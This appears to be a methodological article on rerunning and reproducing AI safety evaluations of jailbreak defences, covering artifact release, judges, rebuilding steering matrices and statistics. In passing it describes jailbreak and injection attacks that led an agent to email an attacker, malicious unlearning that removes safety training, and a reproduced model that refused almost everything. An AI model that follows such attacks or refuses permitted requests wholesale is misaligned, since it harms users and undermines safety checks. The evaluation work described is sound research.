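Authors sometimes have good reason not to publish responses, since a successful attack may have produced usable instructions for causing harm. Luo and colleagues plan to release the judges' labels for every example, along with the coherence labels, the code and the exact software versions, but not the unsafe responses. They will replace the prompts with hashed identifiers. A hash is a short code computed from data, and the same data always gives the same code. One set of jailbreak prompts has a licence that forbids redistribution,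 so they plan to provide scripts that rebuild the test set.

| Authors release | Counting again | Judging again | Generating again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Yes | No | Only with prompts from another source, comparing overall rates |
| Verdicts and hashed identifiers | Yes, including paired comparisons | No | With the prompts and the hashing rule, comparing verdicts prompt by prompt |
| Verdicts, prompts and responses | Yes | Yes | Yes, comparing the texts as well |

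Because the release includes identifiers as well as verdicts, a second team can match the results of two interventions on the same prompt, recompute the confidence intervals and measure how often the two judges agreed. With the coherence labels, the team can also see how the score changes if incoherent responses count as successful attacks.

Without the texts, nobody outside the original group can test a new judge on the old responses, link a retired judge's scores to its replacement's, or check the responses for faults such as cut-off answers. The original group could do some of this itself by running a new judge on the withheld file and publishing the verdicts, or it could give a few vetted researchers access. Russinovich released the responses behind all his reported tables. This was easier for him because the harm in his tests usually lay in an action, such as sending an email to an attacker,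 and much less in the text itself.

Llama Guard's and HarmBench's scores for Gemma-2-2B differ by 47 points. Because the release is restricted, outsiders cannot read the responses behind those scores, but they can apply the same intervention, generate new responses and have people read those. The wording will differ from the original, but the gap is far too large to come from rounding, so it should appear again if the released code matches what Luo and colleagues ran.

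## How to rerun a safety evaluation from raw data and weights

Under most conference rules, a result can count as reproducible even if nobody has rebuilt its artifacts. A team that wants to know how much a method's score changes between builds therefore has to do more than the rules require.

### What publication rules require

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) includes the checklist that NeurIPS requires with each submission, along with the paper's answers. Every submission needs "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", and a released checkpoint or access to a hosted model can be enough. A paper that introduces a new model can therefore meet this requirement even if nobody else could train the model again.

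Other items on the checklist are more useful for a full rerun. Authors should explain how to get the raw, intermediate and generated data, and report the compute for each run. They should also name the source of variation behind their error bars, such as random starting weights, but error bars that cover only the choice of test prompts satisfy this item if authors label them correctly. In its separate code guidelines, NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit both training and evaluation code, but requires neither.

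Of the two badges that ACM awards for validated results, "reproduced" and "replicated", only "replicated" rules out loading the authors' matrix.

For 2026, USENIX Security, a computer security conference, accepts a paper only if a check confirms that the promised files are publicly and permanently available, unless reviewers accept a reason for withholding them. Checks that the code works and that the results reproduce are still optional. Under the 2025 rules on secartifacts, a website about artifact review at security conferences, reviewers award the "Results Reproduced" badge if they can obtain the main results from the submitted files within an allowed tolerance. The rules do not require anyone to rebuild intermediate files.

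The 2026 rules for PETS, a privacy conference, come closer to requiring a rebuild. For the "Artifact Functional" badge, secartifacts asks authors to represent every stage of the pipeline. If a stage cannot run in full, authors may simplify it or run it on dummy data and supply the expected output for the other stages. A reviewer could check a matrix-building script on a toy example and then load the stored matrix for the real test. The *Call for Artifacts* (2026) for WiSec, a wireless security conference, asks authors to include raw data without pre-processing, which at least makes a full rerun possible.

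Authors sometimes have a safety reason to make evaluators rebuild models. *Refusal Is Not an Option* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that malicious requests for unlearning, which removes chosen material from a trained model, can remove the model's safety training. Its appendix for USENIX Security reviewers contains scripts and data but no compromised models. Evaluators have to prepare the malicious datasets, run the unlearning algorithms and measure how harmful the resulting models are. This takes less than one GPU-hour per model on the specified hardware.

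Because the dangerous checkpoints were withheld, evaluators have to rebuild them, which is a stronger test than downloading them. The main claim is that harmfulness rises more than tenfold, an increase large enough for a single rebuild to support. A single rebuild can't show how much the attack varies, however, and the appendix does not call for repeated runs. According to the appendix, different hardware may require changes in six places, including the training settings, so a team with other GPUs could alter the method as well as the environment.

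### Recording the setup and matching the published score

The first step is to record everything that could change the score: the model and library versions, the prompt template, the number format, the batch size, the type of GPU, the judge and its policy, and a hash of every input file. Without this record, nobody could tell which matrix files produced Mitra's two AlphaSteer rates. Even if the paper links to the files, the hashes are needed to reveal whether they have changed. For papers that go through its optional checks, USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* recommend a link that always leads to the newest version, so someone who follows it a year later may download files other than the ones that produced the published score.

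The team should also make its choices before it sees any scores. Wang and colleagues had five people produce reference scores for each ReproBridge task. These people had to fix any unspecified seeds and repetition counts in advance, and could not keep repeating a valid run to get closer to the published value. They kept diagnostic runs separate and recorded why they replaced a result. Where the paper and the released code disagreed, they followed the paper. This rule mattered in the KnowRL reproduction, where training with the released settings made the model refuse almost everything.

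The next step is to reproduce the published score from the stored files. This tests the evaluation code, the judge and the environment while the artifact stays the same. The team should also test the undefended model, because in the AlphaEdit reproduction, most of the unexplained gap in consistency was already present before any editing. If the stored files don't give the published score, the team should find out why before rebuilding anything, because otherwise the same discrepancy will affect every later comparison.

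### Disabling downloads and caches

A full rerun can load old files without anyone noticing. A script may download the original matrix if there is none on the disk, or a program may return saved responses to prompts that were run before. The team could then match the published score without having rebuilt the matrix or generated new responses.

Disconnecting the machine from the internet prevents new downloads, but many libraries then load files they saved earlier, so the team also needs an empty cache. After checking the hashes of the raw data and original weights, the team copies only those files into the cache. To test the setup, the team can remove the stored matrix and skip the step that builds a new one. The evaluation should then stop with an error. If it still produces a score, it is getting a matrix from somewhere else.

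Saved responses are acceptable if the authors say where they used them. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies how an error by the first agent in a chain affects the agents after it. The researchers report that most of their main results come from a cache of responses to identical prompts. To measure how much new responses would differ, they repeated the main experiment on one model under a label that the cache could not match, so the model had to generate its responses again. In every condition, the new run disagreed with the old one on at most 4 of 120 problems.

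They compared the margins elsewhere in the study with this difference of 4 problems. If they had repeated the experiment from the cache, the difference would have been zero and every margin would have looked real. They measured this difference on only one of their four models and assumed it was the same for the others. Their results also show why a team should compare the responses as well as the scores. Two conditions on one model had identical results on all 120 problems, but the responses were different, so one was not a saved copy of the other.

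### Rebuilding each artifact and comparing it with the stored copy

The team should first rebuild each artifact with the original seed and list of prompts. If the procedure is fully specified, the new file should be nearly the same as the stored one. The hashes may still differ, because a rounding difference in a single number changes the whole hash, so the team needs a comparison suited to the type of artifact.

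For a steering vector, a team rerunning the evaluation can compare the lengths of the two vectors and check the cosine between them against the value predicted from the number of prompts. For AlphaSteer, the team can compute the steering strength *a · h* for new harmful and harmless prompts under both matrices. For AlphaEdit, it can compare the eigenvalues and the number of directions that each projection keeps. Checkpoints are best compared by their outputs on the same inputs. Someone also has to read the attack prompts, because in *Blind, Not Weak* a quarter of the prompts for one attack were refusals from a helper model.

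The team should compare the safety scores only after these checks. If it compares them first and they look right, it can easily explain away a low cosine or a missing direction. A matching score can also hide a bad build, such as a projection that blocks attacks but makes the model refuse many more harmless requests.

After that, the team repeats the build with new seeds and then with new data samples. Running these repeats separately shows whether the variation comes from the procedure's random steps or from the choice of prompts.

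### Auditing the code separately

Repeated builds don't reveal a coding error that affects all of them equally. To find such an error, the team needs to read the code against the paper and test it on cases where it knows the answer. For example, with the steering strength set to zero, the defended model should give the same responses as the undefended one in the same set-up. A file of only refusals should have an attack success rate of 0%.

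Settings can also fail to reach the program that uses them. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, ran 1,280 simulations on Pulse, a simulator of human physiology. They found no rejected inputs in the simulator's log, but the log could not show whether Pulse had silently replaced a value. They therefore compared each value they submitted with the one Pulse had stored, and all 10,160 matched. Pulse made one later adjustment, reducing a requested oxygen fraction of 1.0 to 0.9996. A safety team can make the same comparison by printing the layer, the strength and the prompt template from inside the running program and checking them against the settings it submitted.

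The analysis code needs an audit too. In his study of steering in chat and in agents, Pinto found that one of his registered checks had never run. The check was meant to exclude any result where the steering vector did not have a larger effect than random directions. Applying it afterwards removed one of his eight results, but none of the five that supported his main finding.

For ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues used an AI auditor that traced each reported score back to an output file and the script that wrote it. It compared timestamps and hashes to check that the files it inspected were the ones the run had used. One agent looked for violations, such as a copied score, and another tried to refute each finding.

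### An invented example of replacing one stage at a time

In an invented example, a group publishes a defence with an attack success rate of 5% on 200 harmful requests. The group stored the activations for 5,000 harmless prompts, and its program randomly picks 500 of them each time it builds a projection matrix. A second team replaces the stored files one at a time, starting from the end of the pipeline.

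| The team loads | The team produces again | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | The count | 5% |
| Responses | Verdicts | 6% |
| The matrix | Responses and verdicts | 7% |
| Activations | The matrix, responses and verdicts | 21% |
| Prompts and original weights | Everything from the activations onward | 22% |

The rate jumps by 14 points when the team first builds its own matrix, so that is the stage to repeat. The other steps each changed it by 1 point, or two responses in 200, which could easily be noise. Because every row uses the same requests, the team can count how many verdicts changed. If b requests changed from safe to harmful, c changed from harmful to safe and n is the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is

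√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If 5 verdicts change one way and 3 the other, a 1-point step has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the new matrix changed 30 verdicts to harmful and 2 to safe, the 14-point step has a standard error of 2.6 points, clearly larger than the noise from single responses. This shows only that the new matrix lets more attacks through than the stored one, and the team still has to find out why.

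Rebuilding the matrix with the original seed can help explain why the score changed. If the result matches the stored matrix, the procedure is intact and a different random sample was enough to change the score, so the method is unstable. If it doesn't match, some setting, library or piece of code has probably changed. One possibility is the library that generates random numbers, because a new version can draw a different sample from the same seed. If the procedure had used all 5,000 stored activations, nothing at this stage would be random, and a 14-point jump would suggest an incomplete rerun, a changed environment or a coding error.

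The change from 21% to 22% is informative only if both builds used the same 500 prompts. With a new sample, the team would be comparing matrices built from two different random samples. If the rebuild spread were 11.6 points, as in the opening section's example, the difference between two builds would have a standard deviation of √2 × 11.6 ≈ 16 points. A 1-point difference would then be a coincidence and would not show that recording new activations has no effect.

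The size of a step can also depend on the other stages. Suppose that a second judge gives 6% for the responses under the stored matrix and 12% for those under the rebuilt one. The matrix accounts for 14 points with the first judge and 6 with the second, so

(21 − 7) − (12 − 6) = 8 points

of its apparent effect depend on the judge. The rebuilt matrix may produce garbled text that only the first judge labels harmful. To find such interactions, the team has to test both matrices under both judges, because replacing stages in a single order does not show them. Mitra's AlphaSteer comparison lacked a four-way test of this kind.

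### How many rebuilds are enough

The five matrices in the opening section's invented example had a mean attack success rate of 14.4%, with a standard deviation s of 11.6 points. For n independent builds, a 95% confidence interval for the method's average score is

mean ± t × s / √n

where t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the uncertainty in s. For five builds t is 2.78, which gives 14.4 ± 14.4 points, or roughly 0 to 29%. This would fit a method that stops nearly every attack as well as one that lets more than a quarter through.

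With ten builds and the same standard deviation, the margin would shrink to 8.3 points. The team would need about 24 builds to reduce it to 5 points. The standard deviation is even less certain, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 33 points after five builds.

The interval assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and its lower end is slightly below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. The NeurIPS checklist that Abdullaev and colleagues reprint warns against such error bars. The team can instead compute the interval on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate, and convert the result back. This gives about 3.5 to 31%, centred on 11%, but it describes a typical build rather than the average one. With so few builds, the team should also report all five scores.

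A team can easily miss a rare failure with five builds. If one build in ten fails badly, the chance that none of the five does is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. The team would need 29 builds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. One of the five versions of BarrierSteer trained on Ministral let through about a third of the attacks of one kind, so a team that trained it only once or twice could well have missed this failure.

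Five builds of an artifact are often enough when results vary little. For example, the steerability scores of the refusal vectors in *Genesis Steering* had a standard deviation of 0.01. A team can start with three to five builds and add more if the spread in results is large compared with the difference it wants to measure.

### Margins fixed in advance

A team should decide before the rerun how close the new score must be to the original to count as a match. Failing to find a statistically significant difference does not show that the two scores are equal, because a small or noisy study may miss a large difference.

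In one test, Bu and colleagues replaced the first agent's faulty message with an uninformative one, and accuracy on one model fell by 2.5 points, with an interval for the change of −14.2 to +9.2. They report detecting no dependence on the message, but do not call the two conditions equivalent because they had not set an equivalence margin beforehand. They also disclose that they fixed their analysis plan after seeing the main accuracy curves, so they do not call it preregistered.

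To show a match, the team chooses a margin and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the example with five matrices, the mean is 10.4 points above the published 4%. Treating the published figure as exact gives a 90% interval from −0.7 to 21.5 points. With a margin of 5 points, the team has neither confirmed the score nor shown that it is wrong, and needs more builds to do either.

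Margins set as a percentage of the score become too tight at low attack success rates. The PETS rules on secartifacts suggest that results should generally be within 5% of the reported value. That allows a difference of 4 percentage points for a published rate of 80%, but only 0.25 points for a rate of 5%. On 200 requests, a single changed verdict moves the rate by 0.5 points. Reviewers may also consider whether the results support the paper's claims qualitatively, which is the only workable option when a strong defence keeps the rate this low.

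For ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues instead base the margin on the spread of their five reference scores. Their interval predicts where one new result should fall:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/5)

They widen the interval to 1% of the mean if it is narrower than that. A score outside the interval counts as a mismatch even if it is better than the published one. For the five invented matrices, the formula gives 14.4 ± 35.4 points, so any rate up to about 50% would count as compatible. This rule therefore makes a very unstable method easy to "reproduce", so a team that uses the rule should report the width of the interval as well as the verdict.

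### Partial reruns when compute is short

Repeated builds take far more compute for some methods than for others. Rebuilding any one of the models that Song and colleagues describe five times would take under five GPU-hours, while five runs of the FLAME reproduction would take more than 2,700 hours. When a method needs a lot of compute, the team can replace one stage at a time, as in the example above, and repeat only the stage where the score jumps. If that stage is the matrix, the team can record the activations once and use them for every build.

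A rerun can also use more builds and test each on fewer prompts. In the five-matrix example, nearly all the variance came from differences between matrices. Five builds with 200 prompts each and ten builds with 100 prompts each both need 1,000 responses, but using ten builds lowers the standard error of the mean from 5.2 points to about 3.8, provided each build has its own random prompts. This is worthwhile if building a matrix takes little compute.

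Shortening a stage is riskier than repeating fewer stages. FactGRPO's reproduction ran about a tenth of the original training steps and provided little evidence about the published gain. Nanini and colleagues found a similar problem in the physiology simulator. When they reran the healthy-lung cases for 300 seconds, they saw that 120-second runs on pure oxygen had underestimated the level that blood oxygen eventually reached. A shortened run is still useful for checking that the code works, but the team should not compare its score with the published one.

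Missing or faulty materials can be a bigger obstacle than compute. Of the 1,463 tasks that Wang and colleagues examined, missing files, dependencies or faulty code stopped 186, while limits on compute or access stopped 65. The count for compute or access would have been higher if they had not already excluded four papers because of their compute requirements.

### Examples of clear reporting

The report of a rerun should state whether the team obtained each number by recomputing it from saved outputs, rebuilding the artifact, or generating new responses with a stored artifact. Pinto describes his exact match as a recomputation from saved outputs, so readers won't expect new model responses to agree as closely.

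After repairing his confidence intervals, Pinto also printed the original and repaired versions together, so later teams can tell which version they are trying to match. One interval changed from 0.777–1.273 to 0.760–1.295. He explains why three of the eight results have no repaired interval, and lists an experiment that he designed and priced but did not run.

Nanini and colleagues labelled each of their 1,280 simulations with any problems it had. Only 663 had none, but they kept the others in the published data, including 20 in which the simulator failed to produce a usable result. Someone rebuilding a defence should likewise label and keep matrices that break the model's output, because discarding them would make the method look more stable than it is.

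Nanini and colleagues also fixed the random seed and packaged the software in a single Docker image, a file that contains a program and its libraries. For a simulator like this, a second team can reasonably aim to match every run exactly. With a language model, responses may still differ because the image preserves the libraries but not the type of GPU. A fixed seed also hides how much the results depend on it, so in one analysis Nanini's team required a finding to hold under five independent seeds.

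Researchers can submit full reruns to the NeurIPS 2026 track for reproductions of recent machine-learning papers. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the track accepts confirmations, partial replications, and failed replications. The call strongly recommends that authors share their code and archive it permanently.

### ReproBridge's test of improved artifacts

Better documentation can reduce the number of settings that a second team has to guess. Wang and colleagues tested this with AI agents. The model Opus 5 worked through each paper and its released code, and produced an improved package with repaired code, environment setup instructions, scripts to launch each experiment, and a guide explaining every choice. Four models then attempted the same 1,029 tasks in fresh sessions, three times with the original code and three times with the improved package. They had 24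 hours per paper and eight GPUs for the experiments that needed them.

The average success rate rose from 76.4% to 92.6%, with gains of 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points across the four models. A success required a score within the compatibility interval and evidence that the agent had run the experiment. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 21.6 to 3.9 points, and the average cost of using the models fell by 19.7%. Removing any of the package's four parts lowered the success rate, and removing the repaired code or the environment setup lowered it most.

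This is good evidence that many failed reproductions come from missing details and broken code. But a package can contain its builder's mistakes, and every agent that used it could get the same wrong result. The human reference scores partly protect against this, because the five people worked from the original code and never saw the improved packages. They would still miss an error present in both the original code and all five reference runs, or a small error in a task with a wide interval.

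The experiment does not show whether improved packages make an unstable method more stable. The packages are meant to prevent departures from the specified procedure while leaving its random variation unchanged. Because the 398 tasks involved only evaluation, success on them does not show whether retraining would work. The team also left out the 434 tasks whose human reference runs had not matched the published score or could not be completed. Some of those tasks might succeed with better packages, while others might have incorrect published results, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish them.

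The 36 papers are also easier to reproduce than many safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues selected them from highly rated conference papers with public code, and excluded four that needed access to closed models. Safety studies often rely on a hosted judge or withhold their most harmful responses, and an improved package cannot replace the judge or the missing responses.
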